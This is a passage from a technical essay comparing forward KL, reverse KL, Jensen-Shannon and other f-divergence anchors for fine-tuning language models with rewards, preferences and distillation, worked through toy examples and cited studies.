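Λ has to be larger than the highest reward, since otherwise some probabilities would be negative or infinite. As Λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value. For the three messages, the condition is

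0.07 / (Λ − 1) + 0.03 / Λ = 1

The solution is Λ ≈ 1.072, which gives A, B and C probabilities of about 83.3%, 13.9% and 2.8%. Under the reverse KL penalty, the useless message C had a probability of 0.002%.

Λ also has a simple meaning. Multiplying the formula through by Λ − r(y) and summing over all texts shows that Λ is the optimal policy's average reward plus β. Writing r̄ for that average,

π*(y) / π_ref(y) = β / (β + r̄ − r(y))

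So a text loses probability according to how far its reward falls short of the average, measured against β. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no text can fall below β/(1+β) of its probability under the reference model, which is one-eleventh when β is 0.1. Reverse KL has no such gentle floor, and cuts C to about one part in 15,000 of its original share. The gap widens quickly as the anchor gets weaker:

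| β | Optimal share of C, forward KL | Optimal share of C, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.136 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

A and B have equal rewards, so they keep their original odds of six to one under either penalty. Reducing B from its optimal share to one in a million, and giving the difference to A, lowers the forward KL objective by about 0.11 but the reverse KL objective by only about 0.015. Forward KL therefore discourages the loss of B much more strongly when a policy is trained with noisy updates.

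### Why there is no fixed target

With a reverse KL penalty, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a fixed distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for rewards in general, maximising the objective with a forward KL penalty is not the same as minimising the forward KL to any fixed distribution.

The one-score-per-message model shows why. Minimising the forward KL to a target h pushes each message's score up by h(y) − π(y). Reward minus the forward KL penalty pushes it up by

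π(y) [r(y) − r̄] + β [π_ref(y) − π(y)]

where r̄ is now the current policy's average reward. Dividing by β and matching the two expressions gives

h(y) = π_ref(y) + π(y) [r(y) − r̄] / β

This "target" contains π, so it changes whenever the policy does. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, its values for A, B and C are 2.4, 0.4 and −1.8, which do not form a probability distribution. It reaches 0.833, 0.139 and 0.028 only when the policy does. Rescaling the gradient doesn't help, because π drops out of the formula only in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

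The bell-curve picture of forward KL therefore applies to the anchor but not to training as a whole. The reward still acts through the policy's own samples and tends to reinforce whatever the policy already produces. The objective has a well-defined optimum, but training towards it combines reinforcement learning with imitation.

To use a true forward KL, a developer can first choose a target distribution, such as the optimal distribution of the reverse KL objective, and then fine-tune on samples from it. Sampling exactly from that target is usually impractical, but GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that methods such as STaR and RAFT, which train a model on its own high-reward answers, can count as approximations of this approach.

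### Invented text

The usual objection to a forward KL anchor is that it penalizes invented text too lightly, and the optimal policy shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose a fourth message, D, which the reference model sends one time in a million, mistakenly receives a reward of 1.2. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy sends D about 62% of the time under forward KL and about 0.001% of the time under reverse KL.

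This depends on D scoring higher than every legitimate message. If D scored 1, like A and B, its optimal share under forward KL would stay close to one in a million. The danger is therefore greatest with a learned reward model, which can score nonsense above good writing. With an automatic checker that gives at most 1, an exploit cannot outscore a correct answer, provided the reference model can already find correct answers at a reasonable rate.

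Forward KL's leniency can be an advantage when the reference model rarely succeeds at a task. Take a maths problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would solve it about 2% of the time under reverse KL and about 90% of the time under forward KL. This leniency allows both exploits of the reward and real discoveries, so whether it is a fault depends on how far one trusts the reward. I think a likelihood term without a reverse KL penalty is a poor choice for a reward as easy to fool as the sentiment classifier in the previous section.

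### Bad text, badly matched text and missing prompts

Critics can also point out that 3% of messages are still C. Useless answers at that rate would annoy users, and lowering β reduces C's share only in proportion. Getting it down to 0.1% would take a β of about 0.003, which would also weaken the anchor for everything else. Removing the bad text from the dataset is a better solution. If the anchor contained only the reference model's A and B messages, the optimal policy would send A 85.7% of the time and B 14.3% of the time, and would never send C. DPH-RL does something similar by storing only correct answers. However, filtering requires a way to recognise bad text, and the anchor would no longer protect any good text that the filter wrongly rejects.

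A poorly matched dataset can interfere with training even when every text in it is good. Lu and colleagues saw this problem in the French–English–German translation game that Lee and colleagues had used. Their human data came from a general translation corpus, while the game used image captions. Late in training, the intermediate English suddenly deteriorated. At the same point, the gradients from the two losses, which had been roughly unrelated, began to point in opposite directions. Raising α delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the task score. The researchers suspect the mismatch between the datasets, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear, and the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Texts closer to the reward task might avoid the conflict, but they would also cover less of the language outside that task.

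Finally, a likelihood loss gives no direct signal on prompts missing from its dataset, while a reverse KL penalty covers the prompts used in reinforcement learning. But Phan, Yang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that developers calculate KL penalties on the current task, so these penalties don't guarantee that a model keeps its wider knowledge. The two anchors cover different prompts, which is a good reason to use both, as PPO-ptx did.

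Some developers doubt that training with verifiable rewards needs this much protection. Lambert reports in *Q&A 3* that, during work on the Tülu 3 models, such training changed behaviour very selectively and taught maths without making the models worse at other things.

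## The case for divergences between the two

Reverse KL only weakly penalises a noisy training run for losing a good message like B, while forward KL only weakly penalises it for producing a message that exploits the reward. A divergence that noticeably penalises both errors might be a better anchor than either. Such divergences are easy to construct because both KLs belong to a larger family with a common formula.

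### The f-divergences

For each text y, let u be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). It is 1 where the policy matches the reference model, and 0 where the policy has dropped a text altogether. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over the reference model's texts:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u)

The function must be convex, curving upwards like a bowl, and f(1) must be 0. The table gives four examples with their first derivatives f′ and curvature f″ at u = 1. It follows *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), except that the paper's Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is twice the standard one used here.

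| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | f″(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | 1 |
| JS | ½ [u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | ½ log(2u/(1+u)) | ¼ |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | 1 |

The α-divergences are a continuous family that approaches reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. Some papers swap the two endpoints.

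JS compares both distributions with their midpoint. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) gives the usual definition, which for a policy and a reference model is

JS = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(π_ref‖m), where m = ½(π + π_ref)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence averages the KL divergences from the policy and the reference model to an equal mixture of the two. The mixture gives every output at least half the probability that either model gives it, so the probability ratios inside the logarithms never exceed 2, and JS can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy drops one of the reference model's two equal modes, JS is 0.22 nats, while forward KL is infinite. If the policy moves 10% of its probability to a phrase the reference model never produces, JS is 0.04 nats, while reverse KL is infinite. JS therefore penalises both errors by a limited amount.

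### The optimal policy for any f

With a general f-divergence as the anchor, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Adding a little probability to a text y changes J at the rate r(y) − β f′(u). As with forward KL, this rate must be the same for every text at the optimum. Calling the common rate λ and solving for the policy gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

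Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the result in this form in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*.

Both earlier optima follow from it. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, so u = exp((r − λ)/β − 1). The factor containing λ is the same for every text and becomes 1/Z, which gives π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so u = β/(λ − r), which is the previous section's formula with λ in place of Λ. λ factors out as a dividing constant only for reverse KL. Wang and colleagues factor it out for every f at one point in their derivation, but their final method doesn't depend on that step.

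No choice of f changes the reference model's odds between two texts with the same reward, because the formula gives both texts the same u. In the running example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The odds of A over B therefore stay at six to one under any f-divergence from this reference model.

What f does change is the share of the useless message C. For JS, inverting f′ gives

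u = s/(2 − s), where s = exp(2(r − λ)/β)

At β = 0.1, the probabilities add up to 1 when s is about 1.18 for A and B. For C, s is smaller by a factor of e^20, so C's probability is about four in ten billion. At the same β, C's probability was two in 100,000 under reverse KL and 2.8% under forward KL, so the supposed compromise suppresses C more than either KL does.

### Equal β is not equal strength

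This odd result comes from the scale of JS. When the policy is close to the reference model, every smooth f-divergence is approximately

D_f ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ π_ref(y) (u − 1)²

The two KLs and the α-divergences all have f″(1) = 1, so they penalise small departures equally. JS has f″(1) = ¼, so at the same β it penalises them a quarter as much. Raising its β to 0.4 corrects for this, and C then gets about 0.12%, between its values under the two KLs.

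The next table also includes D, the faulty message from the previous section, which the reference model sends one time in a million and mistakenly earns a reward of 1.2. The third column gives the optimal share of C when only A, B and C are available, and the fourth gives the optimal share of D when D is added.

| Divergence | β | Share of C | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.001% |
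| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 29% |
| JS | 0.1 | 0.00000004% | 99% |
| JS | 0.4 | 0.12% | 59% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 2.8% | 62% |

Even with its β corrected, JS gives D nearly as large a share as forward KL does, because f′ has an upper limit for JS, as it does for forward KL and the α-divergences. At β = 0.4, the JS penalty for making D slightly more common never rises more than 0.14 above its value at the start of training, which is smaller than D's 0.2 reward advantage over A and B. Under reverse KL, this penalty keeps rising as D becomes more common. JS and α-divergence anchors are therefore doubtful defences against a reward model that can score nonsense above good writing.

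Matching the curvature makes only small departures comparable. When a checker gives only 1 or 0, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests instead deciding what share of outputs should pass and calculating β from that. For reverse KL, a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, it needs no reward training to meet the target, which corresponds to an infinite β. The same β therefore has different effects with different starting models, as well as with different divergences.

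In the running example, leaving C with exactly 1% probability requires a β of about 0.27 for reverse KL, 0.69 for JS and 0.034 for forward KL. The three optimal policies are then identical. With only two reward levels, an f-divergence can only scale the probabilities of all passing texts by one factor and those of all failing texts by another, and the pass rate determines both factors. Under perfect training with a 1-or-0 checker, any effect of changing the divergence could therefore also be achieved by changing β. Any other difference must come from imperfect training or from a model that can't represent the optimum.

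With more reward levels, the shape of f matters, though not always as expected. Suppose B earns 0.5 instead of 1, and β is again set so that C keeps 1%. B's share is then 2.3% under reverse KL, 1.6% under JS and 0.7% under forward KL. If β is instead 0.1 for both KLs, forward KL leaves B with a larger share than reverse KL does.

The same problem affects some published comparisons. Wu and colleagues derive limits on how quickly a model can learn from preference comparisons under different anchors. The limits are tighter than for reverse KL when f is u log u + (u − 1)², which mixes reverse KL with the chi-squared divergence, or u log u − log u, which sums the two KLs. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) lists the latter as the Jeffreys divergence. Forward KL alone has looser limits. In simulations with ten possible answers, each mixture also got closer to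 its own optimum than reverse KL did.

These mixtures have curvatures of 3 and 2, so at equal β they are stronger anchors than reverse KL. Doubling the reverse KL penalty would also halve the constant that makes the limits tighter. The results are mathematically correct, but they can't show how much of the benefit comes from a better shape and how much from a stronger anchor.

### From a divergence to a preference loss

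The general optimum also leads to a way of training on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO does this for reverse KL, and Wang and colleagues extended it to other divergences as f-DPO. They start by solving the optimum for the reward:

r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ

They then assume, as reward models usually do, that the chance of a person preferring y_w to y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Since λ is the same for both answers, it cancels. Substituting the policy in training for π* gives a loss for each pair with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

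−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

Here u_w and u_l are the ratios for the two answers. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two answers. With f′(u) = log u + 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The cancellation works only if the reference model gives every answer some probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at u = 0. Both KLs, JS and the α-divergences between the KLs meet these conditions. Total variation doesn't, because its f′ takes only two values and so has no inverse. The pure chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², doesn't either, because its f′ has the finite value −2 at zero. The optimum can then drop some answers completely, and the constraint that probabilities can't be negative adds a term for each dropped answer, which doesn't cancel.

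The choice of divergence can matter a great deal when raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues considered a split vote in which 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before tuning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the minority's answer ends up with a probability of about one in a million under reverse KL and 3.5% under forward KL. Under JS with β = 0.4, its probability is 0.03%.

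Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They sampled 25 answers to each test prompt. Accuracy is measured on preference pairs, where guessing would score 50%, and the last column is the proportion of word pairs in the samples that are distinct.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
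|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises as the divergence approaches forward KL, but accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. α = 0.5 beat α = 0.3 on both accuracy and diversity, which a smooth trade-off wouldn't produce, so gaps of about two points may be noise. JS gained little diversity and lost little accuracy, perhaps partly because of its scale. In a separate experiment on film reviews, Wang and colleagues set β at 0.1 for every divergence, and even their doubled version of JS has only half the curvature of reverse KL. If they also used the same β for every divergence here, the JS model had a weaker anchor than the reverse KL model.

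In ordinary reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm, subtracting a forward KL or JS penalty from the reward made training unstable, because these penalties varied over a much wider range than reverse KL. Treating the divergence as a separate loss worked better.

Later work on preference training has sought the same benefits in other ways. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) criticizes f-DPO for changing the optimal policy whenever f changes, and proposes a family of losses that all keep DPO's optimum. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs of answers the model learns from without changing the divergence. Another option is to increase the entropy weight inside reverse KL. When Omura and colleagues raised it by 20%, the proportion of distinct word pairs rose from 0.633 to 0.690.

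*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a function outside the family, f(u) = ½(log u)², which isn't convex. "Displacement" is a known fault of DPO in which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall during training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Forward KL could make the fault worse. Its f′ can rise by at most 1 as the preferred answer becomes more common, but can fall without limit as the rejected answer becomes rarer, so most of the gain comes from suppressing the rejected answer.

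### Fitting an explicit target

All the methods so far combine a reward with a measure of the policy's distance from the reference model. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) instead combines the reward and the reference model into a target distribution p, then trains the policy to match p using a method called f-DPG. This difference matters because, if the policy can match p exactly, p is the optimum under every divergence, and the choice of f affects only the path training takes to reach it. If the policy can't match p, the choice of f also affects where training ends up.

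f-DPG built on generative distributional control, the method that Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that Go and colleagues describe. For a yes-or-no requirement, such as avoiding swear words, the target is the pretrained model's distribution with the failing texts removed and the rest rescaled. The method also covers requirements on the output as a whole, such as having half of the generated biographies describe women. No single text can meet or break that requirement, so the target reweights the pretrained model's texts until the average comes out right. Khalifa and colleagues then minimised the forward KL from the target to the policy.

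Go and colleagues extended this to any f-divergence with one formula:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇ log π(y)]

The average is over texts from the current policy. This has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning with −f′(π/p) as the reward, so the policy can learn from its own samples even though nobody can sample from p directly. The next table gives this reward for texts the policy produces too rarely or too often, after subtracting a constant so that the reward is zero when the policy matches the target. The JS values use the doubled version of the divergence, as Go and colleagues do.

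| Policy's probability for the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the target's | +999 | +6.9 | +6.2 |
| A thousand times the target's | −1.0 | −6.9 | −0.7 |

Forward KL occasionally gives a rare text an enormous reward, which makes training noisy. Reverse KL heavily penalizes texts that are unlikely under the target distribution, and Go and colleagues blame this for the model's collapse onto part of the target. They recommend Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence as a default because its rewards and penalties are both moderate.

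One study compared four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When the target favoured positive sentiment, training with reverse KL gave the highest sentiment score but low entropy. It reduced the reverse KL to the target but not the other three distances measured. Training with the other divergences reduced all four distances, and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence did best overall.

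In another task, the text had to contain a given word. The words ranged from "amazing", which appeared in about one in a thousand of the original model's texts, to "Wikileaks", which appeared in eight in a million. Training on forward KL gave the worst results, even when measured by forward KL. Reverse KL couldn't be used with the strict target, because that target gives zero probability to texts without the word, which makes the divergence infinite. In every task, no other method beat JS on both alignment and diversity. The ranking stayed much the same in sentiment tests with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

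These models are small by current standards. Go and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a target that the policy's network could represent exactly. Forward KL still lagged, and reverse KL still lost entropy early on, though it later recovered and covered the rest of the target. The usual bell-curve explanation, that the model is too simple for its target, can't explain either result. Sampling noise and the path of training seem to account for much of the difference.

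*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the model's limits matter. Each output is a string of three symbols drawn from a set of three, and it passes if its first and last symbols match. The policy conditions only on the previous symbol, so it can't make the last symbol depend on the first. With a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one of them. The policy closest to the strict target in forward KL stays varied but passes only 39% of the time, hardly better than the starting model's 35%. Neither result seems good, which supports looking for a divergence between the two.

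Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply f-DPG to a modern reasoning task with the α-divergences. They train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. The target is the original model's distribution over correct proofs. Their α runs the other way, so 1 means reverse KL, and the substitute reward before any baseline is

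(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

When α is close to 1, the reward is nearly the same for every correct proof, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. When α is close to 0, the reward strongly favours correct proofs that the policy rarely generates. The researchers cap the reward at 10 because training without a cap was unstable at α = 0.5 and below. Models trained with low values of α solved the most problems over many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* reports good results from using JS divergence as an anchor in similar training.

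Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested anchors more directly in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*. They trained two models that build images token by token, changing only the divergence from the reference model. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence scored best or tied for best in 16 of 24 comparisons of image quality and fit to the prompt. Many gaps were tiny, such as 0.3930 against 0.3923, and reverse KL scored best in all four comparisons for one model on one benchmark.

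Chiang and colleagues attribute JS's advantage partly to its f′ being zero when the policy matches the reference model, whereas reverse KL subtracts a constant 1 from every token's learning signal. But Go and colleagues show that adding a constant to such a signal doesn't change the average update. Using log u instead of log u + 1 would remove the constant while keeping reverse KL. The reported advantage of JS may therefore reflect noise in a particular implementation more than the divergence itself.

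### Learning from a teacher

Much of the practical experience with these divergences comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one. The simplest method trains the student on text the teacher generates, which minimises forward KL from teacher to student. A drawback is that the student is trained only to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes.

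Three methods from 2023 approached this differently. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to minimise reverse KL over whole answers. It samples from a blend of student and teacher to keep the student from exploiting poor text to which the teacher assigns high probability, and it adds a likelihood loss on pretraining text, much as PPO-ptx does. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues, has one setting for how often training uses the student's own answers instead of a fixed dataset, and another for the divergence, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or a version of JS with adjustable weights. f-distill, by Wen and colleagues, breaks divergences between distributions over whole sequences into losses for each word. For JS, it samples from both models, because each half of the formula averages over samples from a different one.

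On-policy distillation has since become the common version. By default, according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes an answer, and training minimises the reverse KL from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's at every token. This gives the student a training signal for each token, whereas an automatic checker gives one score for the whole answer. Developers can also use several specialist teachers, with a rule that sends each question to the teacher for its subject.

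*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives the update as a form of reinforcement learning. Apart from a constant, the penalty on each token is the same as a reverse KL anchor's, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The paper's concern is that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into the student's text. A reference model might have the same problem when it scores a long answer unlike anything it would write.

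To reduce computation, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) calculates the divergence over only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each step. This worsens a weakness of reverse KL, which already gives little weight to tokens with low probability under the student. Tokens outside the top 16 are now excluded entirely, however probable they are under the teacher.

Forward KL can help here even when the student generates all the text. At each position, training can compare the full next-token distributions, so a good word that the student has almost stopped using contributes to the loss even if the student doesn't sample it. The student must still reach the position, so continuations it never begins get no training. The direction of the divergence and the source of the text are therefore separate choices, but they are easy to confuse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes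 a forward KL variant that uses the student's samples, but the printed formula draws them from the teacher.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses reverse KL alone when the teacher is confident about the next token, and adds forward KL when the entropy of the teacher's distribution exceeds a threshold, so that the student keeps several possible continuations. This seems better motivated than using the same compromise between the two directions everywhere, because a word in the middle of a fixed phrase has few alternatives and the first word of a story has many.

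The distillation results don't transfer directly to anchoring, because a student is meant to match its teacher. A perfect match would have a divergence of zero under any f, and some researchers argue that both KLs lead to the same student in practice. An anchored policy has to depart from its reference model to learn anything from the reward, so its optimum is a compromise that depends on both f and β, as the shares of C and D showed. Covering more of the teacher's distribution helps a student, but a policy that covers more of its reference model's distribution may keep messages like C, which the reward was meant to remove.

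For reverse KL, there is an exact link between the two problems. Let π_T be the teacher. If the reward is β log(π_T(y)/π_ref(y)), then

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = −β KL(π‖π_T)

because the reference model cancels. Distillation with reverse KL is thus anchored reinforcement learning with a special reward, one that is high only where the teacher finds a text more likely than the reference model does. A reward model or an answer checker has no such built-in preference for natural text. The cancellation also relies on the logarithm in reverse KL, so it doesn't carry over to JS or forward KL.

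*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) comes closer to the anchoring problem because it combines a teacher with a reward to train models that handle images and text. The teacher sees information that the student doesn't. Reverse KL produced large updates early on, and the reward soon deteriorated. Forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less, and the method uses JS instead. One problem with forward KL was that it pushed the student to imitate choices that made sense only with the teacher's extra information. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary reference model, which sees the same prompt as the policy.

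## The case that the direction of KL matters little

GX-Chen and colleagues argue, contrary to the arguments so far, that a policy's variety depends mostly on the anchor strength β, the differences in reward and the reference model's own probabilities, rather than on the direction of KL. They say the bell-curve picture applies only to models too simple to fit their target, and that a flexible model can reach its optimum under either direction. They also claim that with common settings this optimum already puts nearly all its probability on one mode.

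### Models that can fit both peaks

GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the bell-curve exercise with a more flexible model, a table with a separate adjustable probability for each output. The table came close to matching the whole target whichever KL they minimised. A language model is more like the table than the bell curve, because it can give each token in its vocabulary a different probability.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for distillation. Suppose the teacher gives the next token j a probability p_j, the student gives it q_j, and the student has one adjustable score per token. The slopes of the two losses with respect to that score are

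Forward KL: q_j − p_j

Reverse KL: q_j [log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q‖p)]

Training settles only where the gradient is zero. For forward KL, that means q_j = p_j for every token. For reverse KL, log(q_j/p_j) must be the same for every token, so the student's probabilities are all the same multiple of the teacher's. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so that multiple is 1. The teacher's distribution is therefore the only stationary point for both directions, and in toy runs both reached it within 250 passes over the data.

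In practice, students train for far fewer passes. In tests with 10 or 20 passes, reverse KL scored higher in five of six comparisons on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The gaps ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points, and Wu and colleagues call them minor. However, an equal mix of the two losses beat both in four of the six comparisons, by up to 2.6 points. Mixing would have made no difference if both losses had already produced the same student.

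In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) accept the proof but argue that its conditions rarely hold, because the student must be able to match the teacher and training must find the exact optimum. In their toy runs with 1,000 possible tokens, the two directions gave similar results after 300 passes. With 50,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary of GPT-2, reverse KL had converged much further than forward KL after the same number of passes. In tests on language models, 75.5% of word pairs were distinct after training with forward KL and 60.0% after reverse KL, though a second diversity measure hardly differed between the two. Reverse KL also made students more confident than their teacher.

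A small example shows how this overconfidence arises. A teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the student has to give the second and third words equal probability. Minimising forward KL leaves the first word at 60%, while minimising reverse KL raises it to 63.4%. Reverse KL weights the mismatch on the other two words by the student's own probabilities, so the student can reduce the loss by making both words less likely. The effect disappears if the student can match the teacher exactly, as Wu and colleagues assume.

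*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found a larger gap between the two directions when a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher trained a 546-million-parameter student. The student's average loss on text was 2.42 nats per token with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This measure favours forward KL, because a likelihood loss is a forward KL plus a constant, but the different losses still show that the two directions produced different students.

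In distillation, developers can divide both models' scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) finds that the forward and reverse KL losses have the same gradient at very high temperatures but differ substantially at low ones. A high temperature makes both distributions nearly uniform and therefore close to each other, and the two KLs have the same curvature when the distributions are close.

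The direction of KL is irrelevant only if the student can fit the teacher and trains for long enough. The forward and reverse KL penalties also have different optima for an anchored policy.

### Optima with one dominant mode

GX-Chen and colleagues' third premise is that these optima often have only one substantial mode. As earlier sections showed, when rewards are equal, neither direction changes the reference model's odds, so A stays six times as likely as B. If the reference model writes one correct proof a million times as often as another, neither penalty narrows the gap, even if it is weakened.

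Small differences in reward can narrow the optimum much further. Suppose the reward is still 1 for A and 0 for C, but is now 0.9 for B, with β at 0.01.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Optimum with reverse KL | 99.999% | 0.0008% | almost 0 |
| Optimum with forward KL | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

Both policies almost always send A. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and by that standard both have collapsed. Yet B is about 1,200 times as likely under forward KL as under reverse KL. Reverse KL reduces the odds of B relative to A by a factor of e^(0.1/β), or about 22,000, while forward KL reduces them by a factor of only about 17, because the reward gap enters its formula through division instead of an exponential.

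The contrast between the two directions grows as β falls. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two answers each have half of the reference model's probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under reverse KL and about 200 times as likely under forward KL.

Someone who asks for a single message would hardly notice the difference. Over 100 attempts, though, the forward KL policy sends B at least once 61% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the reverse KL policy. The direction could therefore matter a great deal for a system that makes many attempts to find a proof.

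*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a reverse KL penalty prevents mode collapse because its optimum gives every output some probability. The mathematics is correct, but that probability can be tiny, such as 0.0008%, so the model can still collapse in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show how β affects which mode is more likely. Under reverse KL, two answers are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the logarithm of their reference odds. In one simulation, a familiar mode had a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one had a reward of 1, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, the two modes should be equally likely at β = 0.13. In the simulation, the familiar mode was more likely at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the formula implies that the higher-reward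 mode would be about ten billion times as likely as the other.

The October 2025 preprint says that mode coverage depends primarily on such factors rather than on the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives direction a larger role, listing the type of penalty among the factors that shape the optimum, but still maintains that both directions tend to concentrate on one high-reward region under common settings. The example supports this more cautious claim.

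### When one strategy works better

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* extends the argument from single answers to strategies, which are groups of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. On maths problems, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. The paper proves that, with either a KL or a JS penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

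For forward KL, this also follows from the formula for the optimum, since the combined probability of the other strategies is at most β divided by the lead. However, the required lead differs greatly between the two directions. Suppose the reference model uses the best strategy 60% of the time and all the others earn the same lower reward.

| Probability left for the other strategies | Required lead ÷ β, reverse KL | Required lead ÷ β, forward KL |
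|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 | 39 |
| 0.01% | 8.8 | 4,000 |

With a lead of 0.1 and β of 0.001, the ratio is 100. Forward KL then leaves the other strategies 0.4%, and reverse KL leaves them almost nothing.

The theorem also depends on treating each strategy as a unit with a fixed reward. Suppose two methods are equally common in the reference model, one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, and β is 0.01 with a reverse KL penalty. If the policy can only choose between methods, the better one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If it can also learn to avoid each method's failed attempts, the odds are about 9 to 8, the ratio of their success rates. A real model is probably somewhere in between, since it can learn to avoid some mistakes but can't foresee them all.

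In the paper's experiments, accuracy dropped suddenly late in GRPO training, and adding a KL or JS penalty didn't reliably prevent it. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a maths contest, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 43.3% with GRPO alone, 43.3% with KL and 40.0% with JS. On the 2025 contest, JS scored 43.3% and the other two scored 40.0%. The comparison has no separate forward KL run, so it provides little evidence about whether direction matters.

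The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, scored 56.7% and 48.3% on the two contests. It prompts the model with four solution methods for each training problem, then penalises uneven growth in their probabilities, using a forward KL from an even split over the methods to the model's relative growth on each. Prompting without the penalty helped little. Direction may therefore matter more when the target is an even split than when it is the reference model.

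### Changing the reward instead of the penalty

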